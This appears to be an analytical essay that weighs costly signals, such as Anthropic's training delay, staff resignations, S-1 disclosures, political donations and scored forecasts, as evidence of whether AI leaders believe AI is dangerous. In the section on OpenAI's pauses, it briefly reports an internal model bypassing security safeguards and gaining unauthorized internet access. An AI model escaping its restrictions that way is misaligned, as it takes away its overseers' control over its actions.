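Anthropic's shares closed up 15.86% at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, adding about $190 billion to the company's value, according to the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). Amodei's stake gained about $3.5 billion.

If investors reward a company for being careful, a leader who isn't worried will be careful too, so the delay is weak evidence that the leader is worried. But the delay probably caused only part of the rise in Anthropic's share price. Other technology stocks also rose that day, including Alphabet by 7.4%, and bargain hunters may have been buying Anthropic after it fell below its IPO price the week before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported rumors over the preceding weekend that the company had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

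Amodei's expectations when he decided matter more than what happened afterward. He could reasonably have feared that the shares would fall, since a valuation of 20 times yearly sales depends on growth. He also can't sell until at least mid-May 2027, so a one-day jump is of little use to him.

He clearly did expect other rewards from caution. In the same essay he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he uses this to argue that one careful company can improve a whole industry. Because safety measures also attract staff, they cost Anthropic less than they appear to.

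An unworried executive might also have announced a delay just to answer critics. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and days earlier a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Outsiders also can't easily check that the delay is real. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose such a blatant pretense. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who could notice if the delay were a pretense.

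The staff moves are harder to explain as a natural lull. Several senior leaders moved from the teams that build the models, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have announced the delay without moving them. The moves are therefore the best evidence in the essay that Anthropic's leaders are worried, although they could be worried about theft or hacking rather than extinction. A third commenter suggested that slowing down would now put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage, because OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn and Chinese companies were falling behind.

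### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, Axios reported. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company described a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

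A pause after an incident like this is weak evidence that a company's leaders believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Nearly any management would stop and look for the fault after a model escaped its restrictions, because it would have to consider lawsuits, customers and regulators. OpenAI's later decision to run frontier training without live internet access is slightly stronger evidence, because it makes the work less convenient every day.

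Amodei stressed that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of worry than OpenAI's pauses are, since management could have carried on without anyone noticing. The claim rests mostly on his word, but he would be taking a risk by lying, because in September he proposed that embedded evaluators' tasks include reporting incidents.

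### People who gave up stock

Resigning can cost the speaker money. In the best-known case, from 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that May. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, had left in April and refused to sign. The New York Times valued the equity he stood to lose at about $1.7 million, which he said was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

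After the Vox report, OpenAI announced that it would not cancel former employees' vested equity and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo therefore did not lose his equity, but his refusal is just as strong as evidence because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

He also told The New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. If a catastrophe would make the shares worthless before he could spend the money, $1.7 million in shares would be worth only about $0.5 million to him. His refusal therefore meets Spence's condition, since it costs a believer less than it costs a skeptic. But he gave up the money for the freedom to criticize, so someone who feared no catastrophe but hated being silenced might have done the same.

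Because of the exit terms, the lack of public criticism from other former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is weak evidence that they had few complaints. People who stood to lose most of their savings by speaking would have kept quiet whatever they thought.

Jacob Coxon gave up all his Anthropic stock when he resigned in September 2026, two months before the company went public, because none of it had vested. The size of the grant is not public. Someone who merely disliked the job would probably have waited at least until the first shares vested, and he can't recover the stock by changing his mind. He kept his OpenAI shares, so he had a financial stake in OpenAI when he accused it of gambling with people's lives.

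Fame is another possible reward for a resignation like this, and Coxon's post reached a huge audience, but he could hardly have predicted that. He also stayed involved after the attention peaked, speaking at the November protest outside Anthropic, where the crowd wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement (using AI models to build more capable successors).

On October 8, 2026, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio is an academic and gave up no job or stock by writing it, so his advice is what game theorists call cheap talk. He also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and could hire some of the people who leave. Still, his long record of warning about AI makes his advice more credible.

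### What staying reveals

Most people at these companies have not left, but this is only weak evidence that they aren't very worried if protest resignations are rare even among worried employees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of seriously worried employees resign in protest each year and 0.1% of the others do. A resignation then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of serious worry, and staying has a ratio of 98 to 99.9, or about 0.98. An observer who thought an employee was 50% likely to be seriously worried would lower that estimate only to 49.5% after a year in which the employee stayed.

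Staying at an AI company doesn't show that an employee is unworried, because worried people have many reasons to stay. They may think their own work makes AI safer, as Evan Hubinger presumably does. They may also have several million dollars of unvested stock. An Anthropic employee who resigned in autumn 2026 would have given up that stock just as the shares were about to become easy to sell, so a low number of departures in those months would be especially weak evidence that employees weren't worried.

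A resignation is strong evidence of one person's views but weak evidence of what the thousands who remain think. A run of departures among the people who see unreleased models first would be more serious. Nolan mentions that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry toward recursive self-improvement.

If many worried staff took Bengio's advice, those who stayed would be less worried on average, and their reassurances would be weaker evidence. The companies might also become less careful. Amodei could move more than 100 model builders to safety work only because they still worked there. People who stay and people who leave mostly disagree about how much influence employees have inside a company, and someone's choice doesn't show who is right.

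### Why a misstatement in an S-1 is riskier

To win in a US court, an investor who lost money because of a misleading essay generally has to prove that the writer knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the statement influenced the trade. The law is much stricter about an S-1. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over an important false or misleading statement even if the company made it honestly. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they show that they checked with reasonable care.

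Investors paid $83 each for 1.127 billion Anthropic shares. If a court found the S-1 misleading and blamed it for a fall in the share price to $73, their claims could reach about $11 billion.

The law mainly punishes companies for making their prospects look too good. Nobody sues a company for warning of a danger that never arrived, and a warning helps defend the company if the danger does arrive, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. These strict rules make an S-1's reassurances more believable than its warnings. Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risk was therefore weaker evidence of belief than its place in a legal disclosure suggests.

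Fear of lawsuits doesn't entirely explain the extinction warning, because no shareholder could sue after human extinction. But Amodei had been giving odds of extinction in public for years, so leaving the subject out of the S-1 would have looked odd to reporters and to the SEC staff who review these filings. A company whose leaders had privately stopped worrying about extinction would probably have included the warning too.

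How much space and emphasis Anthropic's S-1 gave the danger is more revealing. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentioned existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and that it treated AI alignment mostly as routine engineering. He thought Anthropic wanted to keep its grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He also concluded that its central business plan was to use AI to build better AI. Amodei had written six weeks earlier that this kind of self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

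The S-1's quieter wording suggests that Anthropic and its bankers thought alarm would put investors off, which counts against the theory that the warnings were advertising. If talk of extinction sold shares, the company could have put Amodei's 10% to 25% estimate on the S-1's first page. Doing so would have been fairly safe legally, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that an honest opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. The billions of dollars of liability behind the S-1 gave Anthropic no reason to play down a danger, but its wish to attract buyers did, so the S-1 is not necessarily closer than the essays to what the leaders believe.

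Mowshowitz also inferred from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from accepting embedded evaluators. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced the pretraining delay. This went further than at least one careful reader had expected, which is mild evidence that the delay wasn't long-planned publicity.

Other parts of the S-1 made that six-week delay safer for the company. On the cover, Anthropic told buyers that it exists for "the long-term benefit of humanity" and must weigh their financial interests against those of other people, so shareholders who object to the delay would find it hard to argue that they weren't warned.

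### AI risks in ordinary annual reports

Other companies' filings show how quickly a warning can become routine. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify mentions of AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share of reports naming AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

They also graded how informative each passage was. A sentence such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" counts as boilerplate, because it could appear unchanged in almost any report. A substantive passage must describe a specific mechanism and give concrete details of the company's actions, such as a budget and a deadline for making particular systems comply with the EU's AI Act. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports met this standard, or about one in ten of those that mentioned AI as a risk.

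The language model caught 97% of the mentions of risk in a sample that a person had checked, but its labels for the kind of risk matched the person's less consistently. Jaworski and Sutton cite a study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues of more than 30,000 US filings, which similarly found that AI warnings grew steeply while companies' descriptions of what they were doing to limit the risks stayed generic.

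The most common worries in the UK reports were competition, cyberattacks and technical failures. None of the ten categories covers human extinction. Jaworski and Sutton also had the model generate its own labels for 96 risk passages, and none introduced a theme outside their list. Anthropic's sentence about existential risk therefore distinguishes the company from ordinary businesses for now, but it will become boilerplate if every listed AI developer copies it.

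A change in the wording would be a better sign of belief. Jaworski and Sutton cite research by Brown and Tucker that used year-to-year changes in companies' reports to measure how much new information they contained. Anthropic's first annual report is due in early 2027. A new paragraph about a specific danger its staff had seen in testing would be more informative than repeating the same general warning.

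### Political money

Campaign spending is usually easier to see than internal safety work, and a donor can't get the money back. Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, equals about five hours of the company's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Each founder's share of the cost is roughly $0.7 million, so the gift is far too small to prove deep conviction.

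Opponents of strict AI rules have had more to spend. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections), opposes state AI laws that it considers a burden on the industry. It says it raised $125 million in 2025, about three times Anthropic's gift. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law.

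Spending money to oppose rules shows that donors expect those rules to harm their interests. It is weaker evidence that they think AI is safe, because someone who fears catastrophe might still consider a particular state law useless. Brockman is one such donor, but on November 30, 2026, he and Sam Altman published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, Lotz reported. He may have changed his mind since he first backed Leading the Future, or he may want one federal rulebook instead of fifty state ones. If he keeps funding campaigns against candidates who support binding limits, the donations will be better evidence of his priorities than the essay.

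Amodei's policy proposals offer a partial check on whether Anthropic's gift was meant to hurt competitors. His proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not help crush startups, and it would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs and releases. He also opposes weakening liability law in any way, and wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on that point, though he thinks Anthropic only sometimes accepts short-term costs for its principles.

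A company that wanted rules mainly as a shield would have asked for that protection from lawsuits. But Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors at little cost to Anthropic. Requests like these also carry the least risk when no legislature is likely to grant them. With power in Washington about to shift after the midterm elections and pressure for AI restrictions growing, his requests are now more likely to be granted. If a bill with his liability terms comes close to passing, Anthropic's lobbying records for those weeks will show whether it still supports them.

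## Combining words and money in one estimate

An observer can combine a leader's interviews, share sales and lobbying records into one judgment by stating the belief in question, listing other explanations for what the person did, estimating how probable the act is under the belief and under each alternative, and then updating by the likelihood ratio.

The belief should be specific enough that an observer can ask what someone who held it would do, such as "this executive privately thinks the company's shares are worth much less than their price." "This executive has lost faith in AI" is too vague for that. Suppose the observer gives the belief about the share price a 30% probability before looking at any trades, which is odds of 3 to 7.

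| What the executive does | Probability if they think the stock overpriced | Probability if they don't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells under a 10b5-1 plan | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Makes a large unplanned sale, off their usual pattern | 10% | 4% | 2.5 | 52% |
| Buys on the open market | 1% | 5% | 0.2 | 8% |

For the unplanned sale, 3/7 × 2.5 gives odds of about 1.07 to 1, or 52%. These inputs are illustrative. Their ranking is consistent with the studies of insider trades, but nobody has measured what the sellers privately thought.

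The 4% should cover every rival explanation. Suppose that 10% of executives who are content with the share price face a sudden large bill, such as a divorce settlement, and 22% of those make a large unplanned sale. Of the other 90%, only 2% do. The total is 2.2% + 1.8% = 4%. If a reporter then learns that this executive was getting divorced, the comparison should be limited to executives with such a bill. Perhaps 30% of the pessimists among them would sell, compared with 22% of the content ones, and the estimate drops from 52% to 37%.

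The final estimate depends as much on the starting point as on the trade. An observer who began at 10% would be at only 22% after the unplanned sale, and one who began at 60% would be at 79%. The 4% is also hard to estimate. If it were 8%, the sale would raise the 30% estimate to just 35%, and if it were 2%, the sale would raise it to 68%. An observer who can't say which of these is closest should report a range.

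Public statements go into the same calculation. If 98% of contented executives praise their company in interviews, and so do 95% of those who think its stock is overpriced, praise lowers the estimate from 30% to 29%. With the unplanned sale included, praise lowers it from 52% to 51%. An executive's remark that the company's shares are overpriced would be far more informative. If 2% of executives who believed this would say so, and 0.2% of those who didn't, the remark alone would raise the estimate from 30% to 81%.

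### Mistakes that distort the estimate

Ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent. With the invented ratio of 1.5 used earlier, counting the Anthropic founders' IPO sale as one decision raised the chance that they thought the price too high from 25% to 33%. Counting it as seven decisions, one for each founder, would raise that chance to 85%. But people who sell identical amounts in the same transaction have almost certainly decided together, so 33% is the better answer. Monthly sales under one 10b5-1 plan also count as a single decision.

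The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) showed in *Experts* that a second person's agreement with the first adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's devoted follower agrees either way and so adds nothing. Neither does a follower who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. For the same reason, forty news stories about one Form 4 add no evidence beyond the filing itself.

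Observers also tend to notice the executive who sold and forget the ones who didn't. Suppose ten executives were free to sell, not counting any under a lock-up, and one made a large unplanned sale. The estimate now concerns whether the company's executives in general have reason to think the stock overpriced. Each of the nine who held has a likelihood ratio of 90% to 96%, or about 0.94. If they decided separately, together they multiply the odds by 0.56, which lowers the estimate from 52% to 37%.

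Investors seem to overlook what it can mean when an insider stops selling. Hong and Li (2018), in *The information content of sudden insider silence*, looked at insiders who had sold in the same calendar month two years in a row and then did not sell in that month of the third year. Their companies' shares earned about 1.07 percentage points more over the next three months. Nearly half of these insiders later resumed selling, and the extra return came before those sales, which fits the idea that they were waiting for good news to reach the market.

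Holding isn't always reassuring, though. *The Sound of Silence* found that shares did worse after periods with no insider trading at all than after periods of net selling, especially at companies with a higher risk of lawsuits. Its explanation is that insiders who expect bad news are afraid to sell before it. So it's probably a good sign when an executive who usually sells stops, but it may be a bad one when all of a company's insiders have stopped trading.

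Once the outcome is known, it is easy to find a reading that fits. The arithmetic gives some protection, because if a sale would raise the estimate, the absence of a sale must lower it. In the unplanned sale example, the estimate falls from 30% to 29% if the executive doesn't sell. Someone who would have read a sale as fear and holding as a trick to prop up the price isn't testing anything. Critics who would dismiss a warning of catastrophe as marketing and treat silence about it as a cover-up have the same problem. The remedy is to write down the probabilities before opening the filing, and certainly before looking at what the shares did next.

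A company's act is also weaker evidence of its chief executive's beliefs than it looks. Suppose five executives vote on a data center contract, and an observer thinks each is 50% likely to be confident about AI demand, independently of the others. If each votes according to that confidence and a majority approves the contract, the chance that any particular executive was confident rises only to 69%. The figure should be higher for an executive who dominates the company, and lower if the company may have signed mainly because it feared its rivals.

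### Whether motives matter at all

Some writers on AI risk think attention to leaders' motives is a distraction. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* grants that asking whether warnings are profitable can help a little to decide how far to trust chief executives. But the danger is the same whether or not talking about it raises money. Readers who want to know if AI is dangerous should ask, for example, whether anyone can build an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence.

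Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority*, on Read the Sequences, illustrates the general version of this argument with a sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs the sidewalk is 90% likely to be slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%, but someone who sees the sprinkler running should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know it is night. Similarly, the truth affects which arguments are good, and good arguments affect what experts believe, so someone who has fully checked an argument learns very little more from knowing who made it.

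I think this is right when listeners can check the arguments, but few can fully check the ones about AI. Yudkowsky himself says that a technical argument is just impressive noise to someone who can't follow it. Most voters and investors can't judge whether a training method will keep a superintelligent system under control, and some of the evidence, such as tests of unreleased models, isn't public. For claims that outsiders can't check, Goldman counts the speaker's interests as legitimate evidence.

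He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with only 5% of company-sponsored ones. Suppose, generously, that the nonprofit studies were always right, that both groups tested equally good drugs, and that the companies never reached an unfavorable conclusion about a good drug. Then 62% of the drugs were good, and a patient who read a company study without an unfavorable conclusion should raise the estimated chance that the drug is good only to 65%. But an unfavorable conclusion from a company study would make it certain that the drug was bad.

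A motive can make a statement useless as evidence, but it doesn't make the statement evidence for the opposite. If an executive would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, the warning shouldn't change the listener's estimate of the danger. It therefore doesn't follow from "they are saying it to raise money" that AI is safe.

Listeners can also turn to people who don't share the motive. If Anyone Builds It mentions Lina Khan, who as head of the Federal Trade Commission in 2023 put the chance that AI kills everyone at maybe 15%. Goldman's rule still applies. He notes that people who work in the same field very often draw on the same few sources, so a hundred worried researchers are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions, though stronger than one.

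### Forecasts that have come due

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. In his example, only a specialist in 2001 could say whether an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Outsiders don't need to learn any astronomy to recognize someone who keeps getting such predictions right.

One of Amodei's forecasts is old enough to score. In a talk on March 10, 2025, he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). That forecast has a number and a deadline. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it, but the "may" makes that forecast nearly impossible to score.

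About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged that the forecast had failed, even when charitably applied to Anthropic alone. Some teams there had reached 90%, but AI was writing something like 50% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. "Three to six months" suggests that Amodei thought the forecast about 65% likely to come true within six months, which left 35% for failure. The reviewer estimated winning a little over one bit from him, where one bit is a factor of two. Someone who had put about 75% on failure would have won that much. An observer who had trusted the two equally should now favor the reviewer by about 2 to 1.

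Amodei didn't concede the miss. He told Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff pressed him, he said it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research was more worried by this response than by the miss. It pointed out that he had an incentive to make his forecast look right and AI progress look fast, and advised against putting much trust in his off-the-cuff statements.

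The forecast came true at Anthropic about a year late. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) announced the 90% mark in November, and the company's amended S-1 gives over 90% for September 2026. Redwood Research's guess of 9 to 15 months was probably a little early too. Both forecasts were still much closer than the expectation that AI would remain a minor help to programmers for years.

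The score also depends on what counts as code. Anthropic says in a footnote that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only merged lines that it could trace to Claude. It also warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but it says that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

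That footnote makes the figure much easier to judge than a remark in an interview, and the S-1 adds legal liability. Redwood Research had asked for something like this because it trusts precise claims in Anthropic's official documents. Motive matters less when speakers say exactly what they measured and would face consequences for getting it wrong. But outsiders can't check the figure against Anthropic's codebase.

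Outside evaluators can partly fill that gap. METR, which tests how long a task AI models can complete on their own, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. METR has also found that software developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up, so there is good reason to prefer such tests to Anthropic's own poll, in which the median of 130 research staff thought the model had roughly quadrupled their output. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Evaluators have their own motives, since they need companies to keep giving them access, but they gain nothing from a higher share price.

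One scored forecast is a very short record. State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Publishing misses is unusual. But someone who makes only safe predictions can score 100%, so a hit rate means little unless readers know how hard the predictions were.

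Forecasts with stated probabilities avoid this problem. *2025 in AI predictions*, a public list of scored forecasts, includes one by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. None did, but even a good forecaster would be wrong on 40% of predictions made at 60%, so one miss hardly counts against him. The same list credits Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic, with correctly predicting that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks that year. Observers need dozens of such forecasts from one person before they can judge how reliable that person is.

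In the March 2025 talk, Amodei was also "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident of a bigger claim, that in two, three or perhaps four years AI models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields. Anthropic forecasts "powerful AI", which it defines in similar terms, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated that forecast precisely enough to test and argued that it would probably turn out wrong. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". With a two-year margin, his forecast about code would count as correct, and the early 2027 forecast couldn't be proved wrong until 2029.
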